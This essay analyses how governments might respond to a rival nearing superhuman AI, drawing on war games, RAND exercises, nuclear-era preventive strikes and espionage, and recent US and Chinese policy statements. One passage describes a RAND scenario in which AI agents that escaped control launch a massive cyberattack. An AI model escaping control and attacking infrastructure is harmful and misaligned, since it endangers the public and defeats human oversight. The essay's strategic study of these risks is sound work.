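Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. To check that a country was keeping a promise about military AI, inspectors would have to see its commercial and military secrets. A government might refuse such inspections even if it meant to keep the promise, so its rival could learn little from a refusal.

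One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on ways to mark military systems, such as watermarks that others can verify, distinct hardware or safety protocols. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standards and help companies with the cost of compliance. Companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets. Commercial self-interest would therefore replace some of the trust that a treaty requires.

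The cartel would be most useful for AI with a specific military job, such as guiding a drone. It would do much less about a controllable superhuman AI, because a system that can both run a company and plan a cyberattack has no separate military version to mark. The AI's holder could also comply fully with the standards while racing to build something more powerful, since the standards cover how states use AI and not how capable it becomes. The proposal is more promising as a way for rivals to get used to checking on each other before such an AI exists.

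### Theft, attacks and late deals in Intelligence Rising

People do not always choose as a model predicts, and they can think of options that its designer left out. The game *Intelligence Rising*, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2017 onwards, gives players a great deal of freedom. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

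A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team took two policy actions it had devised and divided its researchers among projects, without knowing what the others had chosen. It could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, taking account of each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Research led in stages to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll usually determined whether the finished system was safe.

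Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was one of the most common events in all the games. Governments and companies spied, mostly by hacking, though some teams tried bribery. A team's chance of winning often depended on whether it could hack its rivals or keep them out.

Attacks were less common. In "quite a few games", the runner-up, usually a government and a company from the same country, attacked to stop the leader from reaching the final stage. The runner-up knew what the leader was doing from the leader's published research or from spying. In one example, China and Tencent launched a cyber operation that would either halt Alphabet's project or put them in a position to steal the technology if the project succeeded. The same access to a computer network can serve both purposes, so a victim that discovered such an intrusion might not be able to tell whether the intruder wanted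 to steal the AI or destroy it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Chinese teams were more likely to use force when two American companies were racing each other and both were neglecting safety. Those attacks are weaker evidence of how rivals would react to a controllable system, because the attackers feared an accident as well as domination.

Teams that played national leaders more realistically often started negotiating near the end of the game. They usually ran out of time before finding terms that suited both governments. Even when they reached a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in a cyber or military conflict. Deception was common. In one game, Microsoft signed a treaty not to push AI further until all the safety research was complete, then carried on in secret. The best outcomes followed early efforts to build trust and treaties with strict verification.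 The facilitators also came to think that a successful agreement had to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would address rivals' fear that whoever holds the AI will overthrow them.

The late betrayals may partly reflect the format. Game theory predicts that players who know how many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma remain will betray each other in every round. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so players will betray each other then whatever happened earlier, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, an average of less than five hours each. Real leaders would have to face the consequences of breaking an agreement, including any retaliation.

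The evidence also comes almost entirely from three facilitators who helped design the game, judged which actions succeeded and later pooled their recollections. They had written records of 17 of the 43 games, and they use phrases such as "often" and "in quite a few games" instead of counting attacks or deals. The rules also made companies race ahead unless governments acted to prevent it, so the fact that they raced is weak evidence, and what players did during the races is more informative.

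At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Eight were entirely online, and none of the others took place in China or Russia. Players who already worry about an AI race may be inclined to act one out, and a British student playing a Chinese leader may act on British students' ideas about China.

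Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company spent most of their turns planning together without being told to, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. American teams formed similar partnerships, sometimes after the government spent several turns persuading the companies. This supports the expectation that foreign governments will treat a company with superhuman AI as part of its home state.

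Russia and the public had no teams. In early trials, the designers found that players who could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it had few useful moves and seldom changed the outcome. That may be true of most countries, but it is a doubtful reason for leaving out Russia, a nuclear power that could threaten the AI's holder without building any AI itself.

### Exercises that put players in Washington

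RAND's Day After AGI exercises focus more narrowly on what the American government should do in a sudden crisis. RAND gathers 10 to 16 people, chosen for their experience and knowledge, for a two-hour session with two turns. They commonly play senior officials on the National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players discuss what has happened and recommend a course of action to the president.

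Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario closest to a rival's bid for superhuman AI. In the first turn, players learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked the government for support.

Many players wanted to help American companies go faster. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

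Much like the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model, the players were therefore weighing the prize for coming first against the danger of rushing. But they disagreed about the size of both, whereas the model assumes that everyone agrees. They also wanted a quick way to check whether the company's claim was true and whether its lead would last, which an actual president would also want to know and might find just as hard to learn.

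In its summary of the six runs, RAND explains what divided the players but does not say how many chose each option. Nobody played the Chinese government, whose decision to race was scripted. The exercise therefore provides some evidence of how American officials might react to a Chinese programme, but not of how Beijing would react to an American one.

Another scenario, which RAND ran four times, began with a huge cyberattack on the United States by an unknown attacker. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that had escaped control. In the second turn they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The scenario is about uncontrolled AI, but the confusion in its first turn is also relevant to covert sabotage, because a state that disguised an attack on a rival's AI might cause the victim to retaliate against somebody else.

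By October 2025 RAND had run nine such scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven's account of the project in a RAND newsletter. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now says it has run hundreds of simulations, which is a large number for this field. But when Girven wrote, RAND had published the results of only one of the scenarios and had not yet compared them all. Girven also says the aim is to prepare officials, not to predict what they will do. The crises that designers choose because they are good practice may differ from those most likely to happen.

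### Exercises that start from AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their successors, and superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. Its two endings, one disastrous and one not, depend on the choices of influential groups such as the American and Chinese governments.

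The group also runs tabletop exercises in which players look for other endings. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one led by a facilitator from the team behind the scenario. The organisers sometimes change the starting conditions, for example by making one government unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. In one version, that government was China's, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. This version can show what a frightened China might try, but it assumes that China would be frightened, which a forecast would have to establish.

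Individual players' accounts describe what a session is like, but they do not show how often players resort to theft, sabotage, attacks or deals. The exercises are also not independent of the scenario, which drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and now supplies the premises for new ones. Similar stories across sessions may therefore reflect these shared premises.

The most important of those premises is rapid AI progress, one of the conditions under which Burdette and Demelash thought an attack most likely. Players who begin with an AI that is already improving itself have been told to expect rapid change, so they have little reason to wait and copy the leader, as a fast follower would. Their decisions are therefore better evidence about a sudden breakthrough than about gradual progress.

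## History: what states did when a rival neared the atomic bomb

The closest precedent for reactions to a superhuman AI is how governments decided whether to attack a rival's atomic programme. Their leaders also expected a new technology to change the balance of power, and some thought they could not tolerate a rival that had the bomb. Unlike players in a war game, these governments had cities to lose, and some left detailed records of how they decided.

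In most of these cases, a stronger state worried about a weaker one that was catching up. They are therefore better evidence of how the holder of a superhuman AI might treat its rivals than of how those rivals might react. The main exception is the Soviet Union, which faced an American monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and its leaders knew that this would not last. The theory of preventive war suggests that they would have been tempted to attack, and some officials were. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea through classified reports, military journals and speeches. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures were the only generally effective defence, and that the country should rethink what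 counted as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs before sending the report to the White House so that President Truman would consider them carefully.

In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the secretary of the navy said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post.

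Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this partly to the belief that America should not strike first, and partly to uncertainty about whether hostile Communist rhetoric or a Soviet bomb would be enough to justify an attack. Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing "except peace", but Gentile warns against attributing that view to the 1940s, when military planners thought more about winning a war than deterring one.

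The United States also had too few bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts the American stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. American bombers lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

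Waiting for a larger arsenal did not solve the problem. Time's *Background For War* (1950) called an immediate preventive war "military nonsense" and considered whether 1953 might be better, once Western Europe could defend itself. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, describes what happened instead. He draws on his earlier article "A 'Wasting Asset'", named for an American nuclear advantage that would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. In April 1950 a government strategy paper, NSC-68, called for a huge military build-up so that the United States could push back Soviet power by "calculated and gradual coercion". The build-up took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. The Eisenhower administration cut military spending and had settled on a defensive strategy by the end of 1954.

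The United States, the only country ever to hold an atomic monopoly, did not attack to keep it. This is some evidence against Burdette and Demelash's view that a monopolist is more likely to be the aggressor. The evidence is weak because the United States had the most to gain from an attack when it was least able to carry one out. A state or company with a superhuman AI could run many copies of it at once and might build up its strength faster than the United States did, although it would still have to turn the AI's abilities into usable weapons.

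### The United States and China, 1961–1964

One of President Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show how far he and his officials went in considering an attack. Kennedy wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his journal that the possibility of an "accidental drop" came up at a White House meeting in June 1963. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows that the State Department's published record omits the passage.

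Kennedy's officials wanted Soviet help in stopping China's nuclear program. In May 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, tried to start a private discussion about China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin was unwilling, partly because he objected to American plans to share nuclear weapons with European allies, according to the documents in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. The Americans then talked to Taiwan about sabotage. The Joint Chiefs had also studied ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons facilities, and found that none was guaranteed to work.

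All this happened before anyone had analysed in detail what a Chinese bomb would change or what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did both. In October 1963 he concluded that the bomb would not alter the real balance of power. China would remain far weaker than the United States, and its leaders wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack on their own territory. In April 1964 he compared four methods of attack:

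- an open American air attack, which would need a great many flights
- an air attack by Taiwan, which lacked the necessary forces and could not hide American help
- sabotage by agents inside China, whom the United States did not have
- a 100-man sabotage team dropped from Taiwan, which could do great damage but would not completely destroy a facility

Johnson estimated that an attack would delay China's bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, behind stronger air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also have failed to find all the targets. One critic in the government replied that Johnson had underestimated the danger, since losing even two or three major American cities would be devastating.

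On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than take unprovoked military action alone. Johnson agreed, but approved contacting Moscow again. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the US national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

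Burr and Richelson say the United States held back partly because the president wanted to avoid war with China, the Soviets refused to help and an election was coming. Robert Johnson's work also gave officials a reason to think they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. He was right that China would be cautious, as it promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not attack its neighbours with them. Burr and Richelson think bombing China's facilities would have done far more harm than good.

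American intelligence on China's bomb program was poor throughout. In 1961 the air force thought China might test a bomb by the end of that year, and in August 1964 the CIA thought China would not test one until after the end of 1964. The analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Robert Johnson wrote in his study that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou might be impossible to complete, although the plant had already produced its first satisfactory weapons material. The day before the test, CIA scientists conceded that China could test a bomb at any time but expected it to do so within six to eight months.

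### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union threatened the attack it had refused to join. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island in March 1969, and more fighting followed. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) describes how Moscow combined offers of talks with hints that it might strike China's nuclear facilities. China ignored the hints until 27 August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. The *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the Office of the Historian reported "some chance" that Moscow would think it could attack without starting a long war.

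China's leaders then agreed to negotiate but began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in October, and China put its small nuclear force on full alert for the only time in its history. Gerson thinks this reaction went well beyond what Moscow had intended or expected.

It is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever meant to attack. It got the talks it wanted without attacking, and China could have responded to an attack with a long conventional war in which its huge population would have been a major advantage. Gerson argues that Chinese leaders relied more on that prospect than on their few nuclear weapons. The episode is a warning against threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project to start negotiations, because the Soviet threats led to talks but also brought a nuclear-armed state closer to war.

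The Soviet soundings were part of a wider pattern in which governments considering an attack on a nuclear programme sought a partner, or at least consent. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys these cases. Israel approached Iran in 1977 about attacking Iraqi facilities. The Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. India wanted to destroy a Pakistani enrichment plant jointly with Israel in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid but called it off at the last minute. None of these approaches led to a joint attack, and they risked warning the target, as the leak did in 1969.

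A state could negotiate instead of attacking. In 1994 American officials were ready to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear programme, but they reached an agreement with its government. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### Attacks on weaker states

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during wars that had other causes. Allied forces attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991.

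Israel raided Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without such a war. Each raid destroyed a single reactor on which the country's programme depended. Iraq's reactor, Osirak, was a French-supplied civilian facility under international inspection, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Iraq would have used it to make several bombs and destroy Israel. The raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) treats it as a classic preventive attack.

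Before the raid on Syria, Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the air force but feared "severe blowback" from attacking a country without warning or an announced justification. Israel attacked alone, and few leaders condemned it. Both raids therefore did the attacker little harm, though nobody could have counted on that beforehand.

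Sabotage let states attack a rival's project with less risk of open war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in about 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced roughly 1,000 machines and continued to enrich uranium, but it did not start a war in response. This suggests that a state can sometimes sabotage a rival's project without provoking a major conflict.

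Open attacks on Iran followed in June 2025, when Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists and military commanders. The United States joined in and struck three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. That war may have had other causes too, but the two governments evidently did not think that eight months of delay and damage had ended their dispute with Iran.

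### What makes an attack more likely

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember the programmes that states attacked better than those they left alone. To address this, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then used statistics to test what distinguished these from other cases.

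Three factors made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking:

- It had fought a violent conflict with the country in question.
- That country was highly autocratic.
- The two had very different foreign policy interests.

Fuhrmann and Kreps reported a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. Fox and colleagues obtained the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code.

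Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. This seems to conflict with the records of the 1964 decision, which show that American officials worried about both, and with Bush's reasoning in 2007. The conflict may be partly because the study counts attacks that states seriously considered as well as those they carried out. A government can plan an attack out of fear, then abandon the plan because it expects retaliation or condemnation. *Striking First* also notes that the political damage from attacking first can outweigh large military benefits, as when Israel decided not to strike Egypt first in October 1973.

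If these results carry over to AI, they suggest the United States would be more likely to attack a Chinese project than China would be to attack an American one. Their war in Korea and very different interests would raise the risk equally in both directions, but only China is highly autocratic. Fuhrmann notes that all the strikes on states without nuclear weapons hit non-democracies, even though democracies including Britain, France, India and Australia had built or considered building the bomb.

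That difference does not deserve much weight, however. Autocracies have also planned attacks on democracies, as Egypt did against Israel in 1967 and Pakistan against India in 1984. American democracy would do little to reassure Chinese leaders who expected an American AI to end Communist rule.

### Whether strikes delay the bomb

An attack can succeed on the day and still fail to stop a programme. The table shows what followed six attacks.

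| Attack | Main target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allied attacks in Norway, 1942–1944 | Heavy water for Germany | Bombing in 1943 cost a few months' production, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| United States on Iraq, 1991 | Many nuclear sites | Some sites suffered heavy damage, while others escaped because the attackers did not know about them |
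| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Unfinished reactor | Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have built another |
| Stuxnet on Iran, about 2009–2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz | Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other sites | Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium |

The 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most disputed. Its defenders point out that it destroyed the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 study of Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and was only drifting towards the ability to build a bomb. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium, which was slower and more difficult than using plutonium from a reactor.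 Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later, when war and inspections stopped the programme.

A successful raid could bring a bomb closer if the country responds by working harder. Suppose a country is six years from a bomb when a raid destroys four years' work. At its old pace it now needs ten years, but if it doubles its effort it needs only five, a year less than before the raid. The raid delays the bomb only if the country increases its effort by less than two thirds.

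Fuhrmann's survey suggests that an attack is more likely to delay a programme that is not close to a bomb and depends on one main facility that the attacker can destroy. This was true of Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Syria had also relied on North Korean help that it could not easily replace. Iran had several important facilities and enough expertise to rebuild. American estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes ranged from a few months to about two years, and Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors afterwards. An attacker can therefore lose information about a programme just when the target has become more determined to continue it.

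### Stealing the bomb

After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union was in much the same position as a state whose rival had just built a superhuman AI. Within two weeks, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained much of the information it needed. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States or submit to it.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, also passed on secrets. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the design the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in 1953.

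Espionage probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two. Soviet scientists learned which methods worked and avoided some dead ends, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and check the stolen information. The information was valuable because the Soviet Union already had talented physicists and a serious programme that could use it.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to bargain. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. Neither would accept the period of weakness that the other's plan required, an example of the commitment problem. Stalin also had reason to build a bomb quickly, because the United States was tired of war and might be more willing to threaten one later.

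### Where AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear programmes were hard to judge even though they consisted of huge plants in fixed places. American satellites photographed China's test tower, yet analysts still got the date of the test and the bomb's material wrong. Arnold's doubts about spotting a bid for superintelligence suggest that AI projects would be even harder to judge. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that rivals can probably see and sabotage each other's projects fairly easily now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. They think this could change.

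A finished AI would be much easier to copy than a bomb. The Soviet Union had the American design in 1945 and still needed four years to make the material for a weapon. Someone who stole a trained model could run it as soon as they had enough suitable chips. This makes theft more attractive for AI than it was for the bomb, and it makes bombing less useful, since the holder could keep copies elsewhere. But a rival without enough chips might be unable to run the model at a dangerous scale.

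Most American AI projects are privately owned, unlike the atomic programmes, and this could make an attack backfire. Civilian status did not protect Osirak, and Iran has already attacked data centres. But an attack on a company might persuade its government to take over the project and give it far more money, chips and protection, much as Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after Osirak was bombed in 1981.

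American policy towards China's nuclear programme improved with time. Kennedy was most alarmed before his government had studied the problem carefully, and the calmer analysis arrived more than two years after he took office. The programme took nearly ten years from Mao's decision to the first test. If leaders had only a few months between first worrying about an AI project and its completion, they might have to act on their first impressions. They would also have less time to prepare an attack, find partners for it or persuade their own officials that it would work.

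Robert Johnson's most reassuring argument was that the United States would remain much stronger than China even if China had the bomb. That argument might not apply to superhuman AI, because a rival's adviser could not say the same about an AI that could give its holder a decisive advantage. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states accept serious consequences when they feel threatened enough, so American restraint in 1964 is a better guide to how rivals would react to an AI that narrows a gap than to one that might put its holder permanently ahead.

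The nuclear record is most reassuring about open attacks on countries that already have nuclear weapons. Governments considered attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in 1969, but did not do so. The nearest thing to an exception in Fuhrmann's survey came during a war in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant and missed by a wide margin. The United States, China and Russia all have far larger arsenals than China had in 1969. Their AI projects would be safer from bombing at home than in a country without nuclear weapons. A rival might see an American company's data centre in such a country as more like Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981.

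## Official statements and plans in Washington, Beijing and Moscow

In 1950 the American secretary of the navy publicly recommended starting a war to secure peace, but the United States did not start one. In 1963 Kennedy's officials discussed bombing China's nuclear facilities and kept the discussion secret. An observer who relied on official statements would have been misled both times, so what governments now say about AI also deserves caution.

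Officials usually speak to several audiences at once. When an American president promises dominance in AI, he may be trying to please voters and investors, but Chinese officials hear him too. A government may also exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to get a better bargain, or try to seem relaxed while it prepares sabotage. Leaders may not know what they would do, and almost everything they have said concerns today's AI. A leader who learned that a rival was weeks away from a controllable superhuman AI would have new information, frightened advisers and very little time.

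Official statements are better evidence of what governments want in ordinary times than of what they would do in a crisis. Orders and budgets deserve the most weight because they commit a government to something. Speeches deserve less, and articles in Party journals or proposals from think tanks even less. Any of them can still affect a crisis, because rivals use them to guess one another's intentions.

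### The United States wants to stay ahead

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. Neither document describes what the United States would do if a rival were about to reach superhuman AI first.

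It is also unclear what winning would mean. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) quoted one definition, in which "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack". It also summarised the case for beating China to superhuman intelligence, which starts from the claim that Beijing uses its authoritarian power to steal American technology. China could still hold second place after an American commercial victory, but a government racing for superhuman intelligence might see a Chinese breakthrough as a national defeat.

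In *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin says it is common in Washington to believe that whoever reaches AGI first will use it to build better and better AI until they have something that rules the world. He thinks this is false. But Burdette and Demelash thought leaders who believe it were the most likely to attack, so the number of senior officials who share the belief may matter more than the wording of any policy.

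In August 2026 Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot", according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models lag by an average of four months suggests a smaller lead, though American companies may be further ahead in private. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to plan an attack on a rival's AI, and would be badly prepared for a Chinese breakthrough.

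American officials complain most about theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI. The government has mainly tried to stay ahead by supporting private companies and restricting China's access to advanced chips. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot start programmes itself, recommended going further, with a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

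### A proposal to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses much more openly what the United States might do if China were winning. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is now at CNAS and worked on national security in the Obama administration, but his advice is not American policy. He uses "AGI" for AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, so some of his most drastic options concern a weaker system than a controllable superhuman AI.

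Stokes divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One state has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both states have AGI.

In the middle two phases, rivals would have to decide how to react to whoever has AGI. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot see it. The same problem is the main objection to deterrence by sabotage.

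Stokes recommends that the American government rehearse the decision to find out when and how it might try to prevent a Chinese AGI. At an event in September 2026, he said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyber operations and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. He wants the agencies to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war.

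He wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. He thinks China's alleged theft of American technology would justify this legally and morally. But he concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets, so the country might lack the skill when it needed it.

William Hartung, who studies arms issues for the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking them for what they might do in future "would be the height of recklessness". This is a strong objection to preventive strikes, but not to rehearsing the decision. In 1964 a careful study of ways to attack China's nuclear programme helped persuade American officials that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb. An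 exercise on AI might likewise show that an attack would fail. But if Beijing heard about the exercise, it would have good reason to hide and disperse its data centres.

Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for striking. He expects AGI to affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and domestic political effects, and the last two could hurt the state that has it. He does not think AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would have to find valuable tasks for it that other methods could not do more cheaply. If he is right, the United States would probably have time to copy a Chinese AGI, which would make more sense than risking a war to stop China from building one.

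China's leading companies now let anyone download their best models, so the advice to steal a Chinese model would matter only if the companies stopped releasing them before reaching AGI. They might well stop, since a government that thought a model was decisive would be unlikely to want it given away.

*January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of an expert panel it held, cautions against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. The panellists thought strategists should ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or change military outcomes. An intervention exercise would do better to start from those questions than from the word AGI, which a company can apply to almost anything.

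American policy and conduct suggest that Washington would first try to win the race by building faster and keeping chips from China. If that failed, theft looks like the most natural next step. The administration has published no commitment to attack a Chinese project.

### Whether China is trying to build AGI

American plans to stop a Chinese AGI assume that China is trying to build one. Stokes considered four interpretations of the evidence and concluded that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but unlike in Silicon Valley, it is not the guiding aim of the AI community in China, and may never be.

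Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both discussed AGI in public, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post on Chinese views of AI risk. Such evidence makes it harder to maintain that China is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) recalls that some American specialists insisted for years that it was not. The forum post also reports an impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

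Executives who expect AGI to be an extremely useful product have reason to compete hard for it, but much less reason to tell their government that the first country to get it will rule the others.

Party journals mostly describe AI as a tool of economic development. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy, wrote in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for China (*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, "Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape", 2026). A month later, in a collection in *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao*, the scholar Yang Jianlei argued that people really want AI that extends human abilities, not another kind of mind (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, "The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?", 2026). Yang warned that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic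 misjudgement.

Some military writers seem to take AGI more seriously. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* translates an article from the Chinese armed forces' newspaper by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu was a major general and designed the forces' first large-scale computer war-gaming system. The translator argues that an article on AGI by him is more than futurism. The article shows that people who train senior commanders are thinking about AGI, but we cannot tell from a newspaper article what those commanders plan to do about it.

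### How a fast follower would react

If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a tool, they have less need to be first, and China could be a fast follower. American companies would pay for the failed experiments. China could learn from their published research, hire experienced people, study their products or steal their technology, and then try to make better use of it.

Chinese policy fits the last step of this strategy well. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for new AI devices and agents by 2027. Yang argues that global competition is moving from model size to practical use, where China benefits from plentiful electricity, a complete industrial system and millions of manufacturers to learn from.

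In the September essay *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), Zhou (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth in an independent evaluation of 189 models. Zhou also says that China's leading open models cost much less to run than comparable closed American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much.

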